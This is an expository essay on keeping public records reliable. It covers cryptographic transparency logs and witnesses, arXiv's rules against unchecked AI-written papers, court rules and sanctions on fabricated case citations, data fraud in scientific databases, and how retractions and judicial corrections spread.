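Readers check all of these proofs against a root, and the operator decides which root each reader sees. Suppose the court gives most readers the tree with the root 57, but gives one lawyer a tree with the root 51, in which the sixth judgment has the altered text. Every proof that the lawyer or anyone else requests will work, including later consistency proofs if the court keeps extending both trees. This is a *split view*, and Laurie and colleagues warn that because of it readers have to treat a log as a trusted third party unless they have some way of comparing what they see.

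The court signed both roots, 57 and 51, for a log of eight entries, so anyone who holds both signed roots can prove that the court misbehaved. But each reader has only one of them, and the two readers are hard to bring together because they don't know each other and neither has a reason to be suspicious.

Outside *witnesses* compare roots for readers. A witness is an organisation, such as a law library or a university, that keeps a record of the last root it saw. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root if the proof is valid. It never signs two different roots for the same number of entries. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

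Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. To maintain two histories, the court needs four signatures on each root, so at least three witnesses must sign both roots. Honest witnesses wouldn't do that, so the court would have to corrupt at least three. If readers required only three signatures, corrupting one witness would be enough. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses have to cheat.

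The witnesses must be able to communicate without going through the operator. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) explain in *Fortress* that an operator that carries its users' messages can alter the ones they use to compare what they have seen. They report that every existing design relies on something outside the log, such as a public bulletin board, a blockchain or direct contact between auditors. Their own design lets users of a messaging service vouch for one another, but it still needs occasional contact outside the service and assumes that everyone is always online. Public records are an easier case, because a few well-known institutions can serve as witnesses.

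### From newspaper notices to SCITT

The idea began with *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), in which Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta of Bellcore, the telephone industry's research laboratory, asked how to stop a timestamp service from backdating documents. Their main solution was to include a hash of each certificate in the next one. To backdate a document, the service would then have to change every later certificate, which its customers already had. They later added Merkle trees so that one hash could cover many documents. Surety, the company that grew out of this work, printed a hash in *The New York Times* every week, so libraries that subscribed held independent copies.

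Public logs became common because of a problem with website certificates. Browsers trust a site if a certificate authority has signed a certificate for its key, and in 2011 intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains. Google's engineers responded with *Certificate Transparency*, first specified in 2013. An authority sends each new certificate to a public log, and the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate can stay out of view for at most twice the promised period, or two days if that period is 24 hours.

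The logs work because browsers enforce their use. Chrome and Safari have rejected unlogged certificates since 2018, so an authority that doesn't use the logs can't sell certificates that work in those browsers. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate.

Software distributors have since adopted the idea. The Go programming language has a public log with the hash of every version of every published package, and users' computers check each download against it. McCann (2026) explains in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* that this prevents anyone from silently replacing a published version. A service called Sigstore logs the signing of software in a similar way.

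In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a general version. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) describes a system known as SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. An issuer signs a statement about something, such as a piece of software. A *transparency service* checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a *receipt*, which is a signed inclusion proof. The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement, and anyone can check the two together offline. The document's example receipt, for the last of eight entries, contains three hashes.

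Birkholz and colleagues wrote SCITT with software in mind, but the statements can be about anything. Certificate Transparency is a special case of it, and a log of court judgments could be another:

| Role | Web certificates | Court judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | Certificate authority | Court |
| Transparency service | Operator of a certificate log | A national archive, for example |
| Watcher | Owner of the website | Parties, law libraries, legal publishers |
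| Whoever rejects unlogged items | Browser | Nobody yet |

SCITT also has a sensible rule that an issuer whose view of an item changes should register a new statement under the same subject, so that readers can find the whole series. A corrected judgment would then appear beside the original, with the time the service added each one.

### Which registries keep such logs

Few legal, archival or scientific registries publish proofs of this kind. There is no sign that Find Case Law, PubMed Central or the US federal courts' docket system does. All three rely on their own staff and backups to keep records intact, and on the public's trust in the institution.

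The UK's Government Digital Service insisted that outsiders be able to verify the history of a register, and it built its registers of countries and similar lists on the same kind of tree that Certificate Transparency uses. It closed the registers service in 2021. The national archives of the UK, Estonia and Norway took part in a trial called ARCHANGEL, which stored fingerprints of archived video on a blockchain shared between archives.

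Estonia has gone furthest, protecting entries in several state registers since 2012, starting with the wills and inheritance register. It uses a commercial service that combines hashes in trees and prints some of the results in a newspaper. This proves that a given entry has not changed, but it is closer to a timestamp than to a public log, because outsiders can't go through the list of entries and notice that one is missing.

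The nearest equivalent in science is Software Heritage, an archive of source code that derives each item's identifier from a hash of its contents. A reader who has the identifier can check whether the code has changed. Few other scientific identifiers work like this. A DOI, for example, leads to whatever the publisher currently has at that address.

The US federal courts are rebuilding their electronic dockets, and designing a log into the new system would cost less than adding one later. Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* listed the rebuilding project and the misuse of AI among the main topics at a September 2026 meeting of judicial leaders.

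### Sealed cases and the right to erasure

Courts have good reasons to seal some records, such as those of cases that involve children or informants, and European law gives people a right in some circumstances to have their personal data erased. A public log whose entries can't be removed seems incompatible with both.

Logging only hashes removes most of the conflict. In the design by Birkholz and colleagues, an issuer can sign the hash of a sensitive document without sending the document, and a service can keep only the hashes. An outsider could still identify a short or formulaic document by hashing a list of guesses and looking for a match, so the court should add a long random number to each document before hashing it. If the court later has to erase the document, it deletes both the document and the random number, leaving a 32-byte entry that nobody can connect to a person. While the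 court still has the random number, a regulator might reasonably treat the hash as personal data.

A public log can reveal names and times even when it hides the text of the records. Anyone can read certificate logs to discover web addresses that a company had not advertised. In a sorted tree, each proof that an entry is absent reveals two neighbouring entries, and one of them could be a sealed case. Designers of logs for encryption keys avoid this by sorting entries under scrambled identifiers, which only the operator can compute but anyone can check. A court's log would need to do the same.

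Wingate's reason for removing his order is a separate and fair objection. People without lawyers do cite bad cases they find online, and a withdrawn order full of invented facts can mislead them. But a log doesn't force a court to leave the order on display. The court can take down the text, or mark it as withdrawn on every page, while the log entry shows that something was there.

### Cost and the shortage of watchers

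The log needs little storage or computation. A tree over 18 million records contains about 36 million hashes, which take up 1.2 gigabytes. Zhang's prototype added about 400 entries a second. At that speed, adding 18 million records would take twelve and a half hours, and after that a court system adds only its new rulings. A witness has to check at most 26 hashes each time the root changes.

Running a log for decades without a mistake is hard. In 2021 a single wrong bit in a certificate log run by DigiCert meant that the log's entries no longer matched its signed root, and the log had to go out of service. Nobody could quietly repair it, because logs are designed to expose such changes. An operator also can't change the hash function of a working log. Laurie and colleagues require the operator to freeze the log and start another, and an archive that keeps records for centuries would have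 to do this several times. Browsers cope with such failures because certificates last for months at most and authorities use more than one log. A court should also use at least two logs.

A log is useful only if someone reads it. The operator's computer can't detect which entries are wrong, and Laurie and colleagues leave that to interested parties. Website owners have a strong reason to check, because a false certificate endangers their own site. The parties to a lawsuit have an equally strong reason while the case lasts, and Mississippi's lawyers found the errors in Wingate's order in two days. Nobody has the same interest in checking a 30-year-old judgment or a table of stroke deaths.

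Volunteers could fill part of the gap. The Journalist's Resource lists more than a dozen groups that copy or monitor US government data, including a Harvard library team that has released over 311,000 datasets. These groups now have to compare files to find changes, as Freilich and Kesselheim did by hand in Microsoft Word. With a log, a program could flag every altered file on the day it changed. If the agency hashed each column and each heading separately, the program could also distinguish a changed label from changed numbers, which nobody outside the agencies could do for the datasets altered in 2025.

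A public log would expose changes to past data, but it can't contain data that nobody collected. Mother Jones' *Trump’s Minions Have Quietly Disappeared Most Federal Data on Gender Identity* (2026) reports that the US health department has altered or discontinued collections on many subjects, including a form that records the deaths of kidney patients.

### What an entry is evidence of

An entry in a log proves that an issuer published a document, and roughly when. Birkholz and colleagues accept that issuers can register false statements, by mistake or on purpose. McCann similarly notes that the Go log lists attackers' packages along with everyone else's. In *AIREP*, a proposal for recording the decisions of AI systems, Abak (2026) adds that someone with a valid key can also leave things out. SCITT's remedy for omissions is for readers to reject any statement without a receipt. That works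 for browsers, but a judge can't ignore a genuine precedent because a clerk forgot to log it.

A public log would correctly have issued a valid receipt for Wingate's first order on 20 July, despite its invented plaintiffs and four untraceable witnesses, because a federal court did issue the order. It would have recorded the corrected version, which included a non-existent case, just as accurately. Neither a log entry nor a signature would have made the paper under Alan Said's name genuine, but a log entry would have prevented the journal from later denying that it published the paper.

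## Checks before a record is admitted

A public log can record a false statement as easily as a true one, so someone has to catch false records before they are logged. Registries' methods vary widely, and many registries check who is submitting a record, or its format, more closely than whether it is true.

| Registry | What it checks before admission | Who does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | That an established author vouches for a newcomer, and that the paper looks like research | Volunteers |
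| Court docket | That somebody has signed the document | The person filing it, then the opponent and the judge |
| Protein Data Bank | That a proposed molecular structure fits the measurements | Software and paid staff |
| GenBank, a public archive of DNA sequences | Format and signs of contamination | Software and paid staff |
| CVE, the main public list of software flaws | That a report describes a distinct flaw | Authorised organisations, often the software's maker |
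| ISO | That national standards bodies want the standard and approve its text | Experts, usually paid by their employers |

### How arXiv admits a paper

arXiv tightened its rules four times in the year to October 2026, as Gault (2026) recounts. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the reason. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

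arXiv requires anyone posting in a field for the first time to get an endorsement from an established author in that field. Until 21 January 2026, an email address at a reputable research institution was enough, according to Jones (2026). Endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the field within the past five years. arXiv asks them to know the newcomer or see the paper, but does not ask them to read it in detail.

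Endorsers therefore do some of the gatekeeping, without pay. Monperrus, a software researcher who gets many requests, has three tests for applicants, the first of which is having a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity. The endorsement requirement also burdens people without academic contacts. One independent researcher proposed that arXiv accept provisional submissions from unendorsed authors and review the papers itself. According to the researcher's *Open Letter* (2026), arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions", even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation.

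Volunteer moderators then check that each paper is original, of interest to the field and properly prepared. They can decline it or move it to another category, but they don't review it as a journal would. Their decision matters because a paper becomes part of the permanent record once arXiv announces it. arXiv can later mark a paper as withdrawn, but it considers requests for removal only if the submitter had no right to license the work.

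Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). arXiv complained that many reviews were "little more than annotated bibliographies" (404 Media). *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) tested the reasoning behind the rule with software that detects AI writing. Review papers were more likely to be AI-written, but there were almost six times as many AI-written papers of other kinds, which the rule doesn't cover. Under the rule, the section on computers and society could lose half its papers.

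### The one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced its harshest rule in May 2026. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a language model's output, they face a one-year ban. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each of their papers before arXiv will take it. His examples, which 404 Media quotes, were hallucinated references and a model's remarks to the author, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note that a table's numbers were only illustrative.

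The condition after the ban seems milder in practice. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv imposes it in some cases, depending on the reason for the ban, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers.

Detection software or a reader's complaint alerts arXiv to a suspect paper. Moderators have to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it, according to The Next Web, and the author can appeal. arXiv's general procedure for disputed decisions, *Appealing a moderation decision*, asks authors whose papers were declined to send the support desk their reasons for appealing and a copy of the paper. An appellate moderator usually decides within two weeks. arXiv gives no detailed feedback and allows no second appeal, although a section chair can look into procedural mistakes. That may be adequate for one declined paper, but an author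 facing a year's ban should get reasons.

A chatbot's remark left in a paper is very clear evidence that the author used a language model. A reference that nobody can find is weaker evidence, since İlter found only 13 fabricated entries among 326 doubtful ones. Even a reference known to be fake doesn't prove that the author used a language model, because authors also copy references from one another's papers. It does suggest that the author never opened the cited work, which is reasonable to penalise.

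arXiv holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the collaboration to identify and discipline the member responsible, whom arXiv may also suspend. Sigurðsson describes several incidents in which a member posted a paper without the collaboration's approval, or a stranger added the collaboration's name without telling it.

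In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), some scholars thought a year's ban too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina, who keeps the list of hijacked journals, welcomed the ban because she thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills. But most fabricated references on arXiv seem to come from careless ordinary authors, who would be banned for a year.

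Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule, because staff have to judge every case and answer appeals. If 3.6% of October's submissions had fabricated references, a rate in line with the rise Zhao and colleagues measured, that would be about 1,500 papers, or 50 a day.

Richardson adds that if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the rest have little reason to change. I'm less sure, since checking takes an author so little time. If arXiv caught one offender in 50, the expected penalty would be about a week's ban, and a researcher might well spend an hour checking references to avoid that. But this only works if authors know about the rule and know that their references might be fake.

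arXiv's latest measure, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Dietterich said that a relatively small proportion of authors were using up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Yet arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is usually busier than September, so the cap may still have had some effect. But it cannot do much about a flood of people who each submit one or two papers. The blogger telescoper (2026) also expects large collaborations to avoid it by having different co-authors submit.

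Declined papers count towards the limit. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science enters the record each month, regardless of how much is being done. The limit holds back productive researchers who use AI well. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its tools, though Sigurðsson warns that each new tool soon goes out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

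### What a signature on a court filing promises

Courts accept almost any document in the proper form, because refusing one could deny somebody a hearing. They rely on the person who signs it and on penalties afterwards.

Some courts first required filers to disclose AI use. In February 2026 Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit (2026) ordered everyone who used generative AI to say so on the face of the filing and to certify that they had checked its facts and citations. Other circuits wrote their own versions. From 15 June, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) replaced these local requirements with an amended state rule, under which anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Local courts may no longer require disclosure of AI use.

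The Florida approach is better, because the judge doesn't have to find out how a fake got into the document. Under Florida's rule it would not have mattered whether the barrister in *Ayinde* had used AI. Signers vouch for the merits of a document only "to the best of" their knowledge, but the rule's new clause on citations has no such qualification, so an honest mistake is still a breach. After giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard, the judge may respond with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

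Under New York's rule, as described in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026), lawyers and parties who plan to use AI must understand its limitations and make sure their filings cite no fictitious authorities.

### Whether penalties have reduced fake citations

Fines have gone up. In April 2025 a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that by December, a federal court in Oregon had fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for a lack of candour, and an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their fakes. Payments to the opposing firm are especially sensible because they return the cost of checking to whoever caused it.

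Fakes kept appearing as fines rose, and Charlotin's database grew almost fivefold between early June and late December 2025, to 712 cases. Its quarterly count fell during 2026, but either penalties or better models could explain that. People without lawyers, who file most of the fakes, are also unlikely to have read about fines on lawyers. Penalties may have made lawyers more careful, but these totals can't show it. Comparing lawyers' filings in Florida with those in states without such a rule, before and after June 2026, would give much better evidence.

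### When a judge relies on the fake

Penalties for lawyers do not prevent judges from relying on their own bad research. In August 2024 an Indian tribunal opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed a loan from Jammu and Kashmir Bank. The tribunal relied on six precedents, three of which do not exist. The other three are real decisions, one cited under the wrong name, but the paragraphs quoted from them are invented. The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them itself. An appeal tribunal repeated the list in September 2025 without noticing the errors.

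In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India set both rulings aside on 2 July 2026. The judges held that a decision based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". They said it must be set aside even if only "an iota" of fake material entered the reasoning, and whether or not that material affected the result. They expressed no view on the guarantee, sent the case back and asked for a new decision within two weeks if possible. They also called it misconduct for an advocate to cite AI-generated judgments without verifying them, and told the Bar Council of India to propose preventive guidance and disciplinary action.

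This gives judges a strong reason to check their own citations, and it removes rulings that later courts might otherwise follow. But it burdens the parties. The bank had cited none of the fakes, yet it lost an order that was nearly two years old and has to argue the case again. Anyone who has lost a case in India now has a reason to search the ruling for one bad citation. Appeal courts commonly let a decision stand if the error made no difference, and that seems the better rule for a single stray citation in a long judgment. But all six precedents in this case were defective, so a rehearing was clearly right.

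The judges noted that courts implicitly trust lawyers' citations and that verifying every one would be a hardship. But Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* describes an advocate who tried to shift responsibility for a compilation of judgments to the clients. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* argues for compulsory verification before filing. A court's filing system could do most of this by looking up each citation and returning the unmatched ones to the filer, who would have to correct them or attach a copy of the case.

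### Crystals, genes and software flaws

Curators of scientific databases can ask for the evidence behind a record. For example, researchers work out how the atoms in a crystal are arranged by firing X-rays at it, measuring the brightness of thousands of scattered beams, and looking for the arrangement that would produce that pattern. Anyone with the measurements can test whether the claimed structure fits them.

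In 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham concluded that a former researcher had probably fabricated about a dozen structures in the Protein Data Bank. Suspicion began with a structure published in 2006. Other crystallographers examined its measurements and found no sign of the disordered water that fills the gaps in real protein crystals. The Protein Data Bank has required depositors to supply these measurements since February 2008, and it now publishes a report on how well each structure fits its measurements.

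In 2010 the editors of a crystallography journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, announced that two groups at a Chinese university had invented at least 70 structures, all of which had passed the journal's checking software. The groups had taken genuine measurements of one crystal and swapped a few atoms in the model to create a series of "new" compounds. The fraud was discovered because supposedly different crystals had almost identical measurements, which nobody could have noticed without the deposited data. In 2022 the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which keeps the main database of small-molecule structures, flagged nearly 1,000 entries linked to a paper mill.

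Depositing data makes forgery harder but not impossible. A competent forger can calculate the measurements that an invented structure would produce and add realistic noise, and AI makes that easier. Raw detector images would be harder to fake, though they take far more storage.

DNA sequences are harder to check because almost any string of the four letters is possible, so an invented sequence need not contradict anything. The best-documented problem in GenBank is accidental contamination. In 2020 the biologists Martin Steinegger and Steven Salzberg found more than two million entries that included DNA from other organisms. GenBank screens for contamination, but submitters are responsible for the content of their entries and normally have to make any corrections.

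The list of software flaws includes reports that the software's developers reject. In August 2023 an entry appeared for curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. An anonymous person had requested it without telling the developers. The US government's vulnerability database rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. It was a minor bug, fixed in 2019, that could make curl retry a download too soon. The developers got the rating cut to 3.3 but could not get the entry deleted, so it remains, marked as disputed. In January 2024 the curl project gained the authority to issue entries for its own software. This keeps out bogus reports, but it also lets developers judge complaints about their own work.

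Curl was then flooded with false AI-generated reports. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit them. A ban on AI would have been a mistake, since in 2025 a researcher using AI tools had sent curl a long list of genuine bugs. arXiv and Florida's Supreme Court also judge submissions by their content rather than by whether AI was used.

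### Standards bodies

A forger would find it very hard to get an invented standard into ISO's catalogue. A national standards body, or one of a few other organisations, has to propose the standard. Two-thirds of the committee members who vote must approve the proposal, and at least four or five of them must commit experts to the work. The draft then goes through rounds of comments and a vote by national bodies, and it fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative. The process often takes about three years. Participants or their employers pay for the time and travel, which favours large companies over small firms and consumers.

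Anyone can upload a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Software checks little beyond its format, and the draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. A draft becomes a standard only after broad agreement in a working group, a public call for comments and approval by a steering group. This process took nearly four years for SCITT, the general design for public logs.

Language models make drafts easier to write, but a standard still needs votes and years of argument, and no invented text is known to have become a standard at either body. The more likely problem is that a careless author or a model will cite a draft as a standard when nobody but its writer has agreed to it, because the draft has an official-looking name and an address on the Task Force's own website.

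### What each check costs newcomers

Identity checks stop invented people and throwaway accounts. They catch few careless authors, because an endorsed researcher can still post fabricated references, and they are hardest for people outside universities to pass. They also verify only one person per submission. Emailing every listed author to confirm authorship would protect people like Alan Said, whose name a journal put on an AI-generated paper, and would take real newcomers almost no effort.

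Requiring people to deposit their evidence treats newcomers and professors alike, provided that they can all get it. Litigants who have to attach every case they cite may not be able to, because some cases are available only from paid databases. The copies also have to come from a registry, because a litigant could otherwise file cases written by a language model, as a New York lawyer did in 2023.

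Automatic screening takes little effort, but existing tools raise so many false alarms that a registry should not reject submissions based on their results alone. Wrongful rejections would most affect authors who cite theses, old books or works in less common languages. A warning that only the submitter sees is much safer, because an author who gets a false alarm can ignore it. Human reviewers can judge things that software can't, but they are scarce, and even peer reviewers miss most fabricated references.

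The timing of the check matters most for people without lawyers. Florida's rule binds them as soon as they sign, even if they have never heard of it, and they can lose their case for breaking it. If the filing system warned them before they signed that it could not find three of the cases they cited, they could remove those citations before a judge or an opponent spent time on them.

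## Correcting the record without spreading the forgery

A warning before filing won't stop every fake, and once a court or journal has let one in, somebody has to correct the record. The correction usually has to describe the fake, which puts the description in an official document.

### How an invented case reached Westlaw and Lexis

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and on 1 March 2023 his lawyers replied with a filing that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals court ruling on whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor Judge Castel could find it. Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce it, and they filed an excerpt that ChatGPT had also written.

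The Southern District of New York (2023) recorded in an order of 4 May that neither of the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, had the case. The appeal court's clerk confirmed that the case had never existed, but seven weeks later both databases had it.

On 22 June 2023, Judge Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*). He found that anyone who read the opening of *Varghese*, one of the fake opinions, would have seen that it made no sense. It starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel attached a copy as an appendix, watermarked with an instruction not to cite it.

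UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts how a University of North Carolina librarian spent that night refreshing both databases. Both had imported the fake's full text along with the ruling and turned the fake's citations into live links. Within a few days, both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image of the fake, which people can read but an ordinary text search will miss.

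By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Lexis and 265 times according to Westlaw. Only one, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had cited *Varghese*. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), it gave *Varghese* as an example of a case that does not exist while fining another lawyer $2,500.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that quoting fakes is harmless. *Varghese* is probably the best-known fake in American law, and both companies acted within days. The count also leaves out lawyers' briefs and the output of AI systems. In one early leak that Castel recorded, the counsel defending the lawyers against sanctions accidentally listed three of the fake cases in a brief's table of authorities, then noticed and corrected the mistake.

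Accounts of the fake also differ in their details. Castel's order dates *Varghese* to 2019, one of the lawyers' declarations to 2009, and the librarian's account to 2018. No registry entry can settle the matter, so Castel's appendix has become the reference copy. The corrections contain errors too. The order of 4 May gave the real case at that citation as *A.D. v Azar* instead of *J.D. v. Azar*, and the opinion in *Fletcher* refers readers to page 151 of a ruling that begins on page 443.

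### Warnings on the two platforms in 2026

Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice at the top of any opinion in which they think a court discusses invented citations. They leave the citation in the text but don't link it to anything. UNC Law Library compared them in June 2026, when Lexis was replacing the warning it had used since 2023:

| | Westlaw | Lexis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" | "references to unverifiable citations that may be invalid" |
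| Signal | Editor's note | Boxed notice with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark |
| Opinions marked by 5 June 2026 | 797 | 889 |
| Federal | 645 | 673 |
| State or territorial | 152 | 216 |

The totals differ by 92, so at least one platform must be missing some. Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases at about the same time. Some of those may not be on either platform, but a reader still can't assume that an unmarked opinion is free of fakes.

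Removing links has been the hardest part. Both platforms have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation, which makes the fake look genuine to anyone who doesn't click. Lexis now wants to quarantine suspect citations so its software can't link them. It also plans to let readers jump to the first one and see which of four problems it has: an invented citation, an invented name on a real citation, an invented quotation, or an invented ruling attributed to a real case.

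Both notices are weakly worded. Castel established that *Varghese* does not exist, so "may be invalid" understates his finding. Westlaw also states in its notice that the citations are not attributable to the court, which would be false for an order like Wingate's, where the judge's own staff introduced the errors. A separate symbol is a good idea because the existing ones already have meanings. For example, Westlaw's 2025 print of the Southern District of New York's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) has a yellow flag at the top because a Wyoming court distinguished the ruling.

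The notices also appear only on the platforms, so someone who downloads the same opinion from a court's website won't see the editor's note or the pink triangle.

### Whether judges should print the fake

Judges who sanction someone for citing a fake case can print its name and citation, leave them out, or print them with a warning.

The strongest reason for judges to print fake citations in their rulings is that readers can then check the judge's work. Because indexes have gaps, a judge could mistake an obscure case for an invented one. The exact text also helps show where a fake came from. The lawyer in *Fletcher* blamed free legal websites for her invented quotations, and the court disproved this for three of the sites by searching their summaries of every case she had cited. Lee, who keeps the list of British cases, says that full citations have greatly helped people who study why these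 errors happen. If someone else cites the same fake, a search will also lead to the ruling that exposed it, though this benefit is small because models mostly invent new references instead of repeating old ones.

The main objection is that search tools may extract a fake citation even from a judgment that identifies it as fake. *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not*, by D'Avola, an assistant editor of the Weekly Law Reports, explains that this can happen because a fake citation has the same structure as a real one. The editors of those reports check every citation before publishing a case, but nobody does this for the thousands of judgments that appear only online. A fake can also spread through a real source. The last of eight types of error in Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* is a real source that already contains somebody else's invented authority,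 which a reader won't detect just by checking that the source exists.

In a California dispute over a dog, people copied an invented citation from one document to the next, according to Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers*. It went from a Reddit post into one party's declaration, then into a lawyer's letter, the opposing lawyer's draft of the court's order, the order that the judge signed, and finally the appeal papers. Nobody looked it up, and once the judge signed, the citation had the authority of a court order.

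Some Australian judges have started leaving fake citations out of their judgments. In March 2025, the court in *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia* (Rofe, Hespe and Kennett, 2025) replaced the citation of a non-existent case with "[citation redacted]" so that the false information would not spread through "artificial intelligence systems having access to these reasons". A litigant who wanted Justice Rofe to withdraw from her appeal had cited it as a case in which the judge refused to do so. Justice Wheatley of the same court did the same that August. The choice remains with each judge. The Federal Court of Australia's practice note of April 2026, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GPN-AI)*, requires parties to confirm that the cases they cite exist but gives judges no instructions about printing fake ones.

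English judges still print the names of fake cases in full. The Law Gazette reported that the barrister Jim Sturman told them to write "fake case 1" instead. Numbering the fakes is better than simply redacting their names, because a judge discussing several can tell them apart.

Redacting a citation can leave the claim it supported in the record. The passage that the Australian court quoted omits the citation but still contains the litigant's claim that Justice Rofe had refused to withdraw from other cases. The court corrected the claim in the next paragraph, but software that extracts only the passage would lose the correction. Redaction also makes the problem harder to measure, as Macintosh Zheng's count of Canadian decisions showed.

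A judge could redact a fabricated citation and print its hash instead, though no court appears to do this. Anyone who already had the citation could hash it and compare the result, but search engines and language models would not pick up the citation itself. A determined researcher could recover a neutral citation by trying a few thousand numbers, which would do no harm.

Marked quotation is a compromise, and how well it works depends on where the mark is. Castel did one part of it very well. For five of the six invented cases that *Varghese* cites, he named the real case at that citation, so a reader who meets "516 F.3d 1237" learns that it falls within a decision about the Miccosukee Tribe. The court in *Fletcher* did worse, listing 16 suspect quotations in a table with the headings "Citation" and "Quotation". They are labeled suspect only in the sentence above the table, so each entry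 looks like a genuine line from a real case. Removing links wouldn't help, because most of the cited cases exist.

According to AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, the California appeal court began its opinion by warning readers that it discusses citations that "are incorrect or do not actually exist". Unlike a platform's notice, this warning is part of the opinion, so it appears in every full copy.

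Most judges should probably name a fake case once, say in the same sentence that it doesn't exist and what is at that citation instead, and call it "fake case 1" from then on. A long forgery such as *Varghese* should stay in the case file as a separate exhibit, because a ruling can describe its defects without reproducing it. Full redaction makes sense when the fake harms a real person.

### How a retraction travels

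Scientific journals have far more experience of withdrawing records. A *retraction* is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines most large publishers follow, advises journals to leave the paper online, mark it clearly and publish a free notice that gives the reason. The notice then has to reach people who will never visit the journal's website, which takes several steps:

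1. The publisher gives the notice its own DOI, links it to the paper, and adds "RETRACTED" to the paper's title and usually a watermark to the PDF.
2. It sends Crossref a record that names the paper's DOI, the type of update and the date.
3. Retraction Watch's staff look for notices by hand and enter them in a database with the reasons. Crossref bought the database in 2023 and made it free.
4. If PubMed lists the journal, the US National Library of Medicine links the notice to the paper's entry and labels the paper as retracted.
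5. Search engines and reference managers pick up the status from these sources, if they look. Zotero, a free reference manager, checks its users' collections against the Retraction Watch data and warns them.

Retraction notices get lost at every step between publisher and reader. The Retraction Watch database listed about 43,000 retractions when Crossref bought it, while publishers had registered only about 14,000 with Crossref. Software that relied on publishers' registrations would have missed at least two-thirds of the retractions. Google Scholar has generally shown the title it finds on a web page, so a reader sees a warning there only if the publisher added one to the title. Copies on university websites, earlier preprints and PDFs on researchers' computers often stay unchanged. In 2024 the US National Information Standards Organization published voluntary recommendations on who should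 pass on which retraction information.

In 2021, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Some of the others were probably written before the notice appeared, and it can be fair to cite a retracted paper for a point that the retraction doesn't affect, but neither reason is likely to explain most of the omissions.

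Schneider and other colleagues had earlier tracked citations to a paper on a trial of omega-3 supplements in patients with lung disease, which a journal retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 later citations whose wording they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction. They also looked for the retraction notice through eight databases, and only one consistently led them to its full text.

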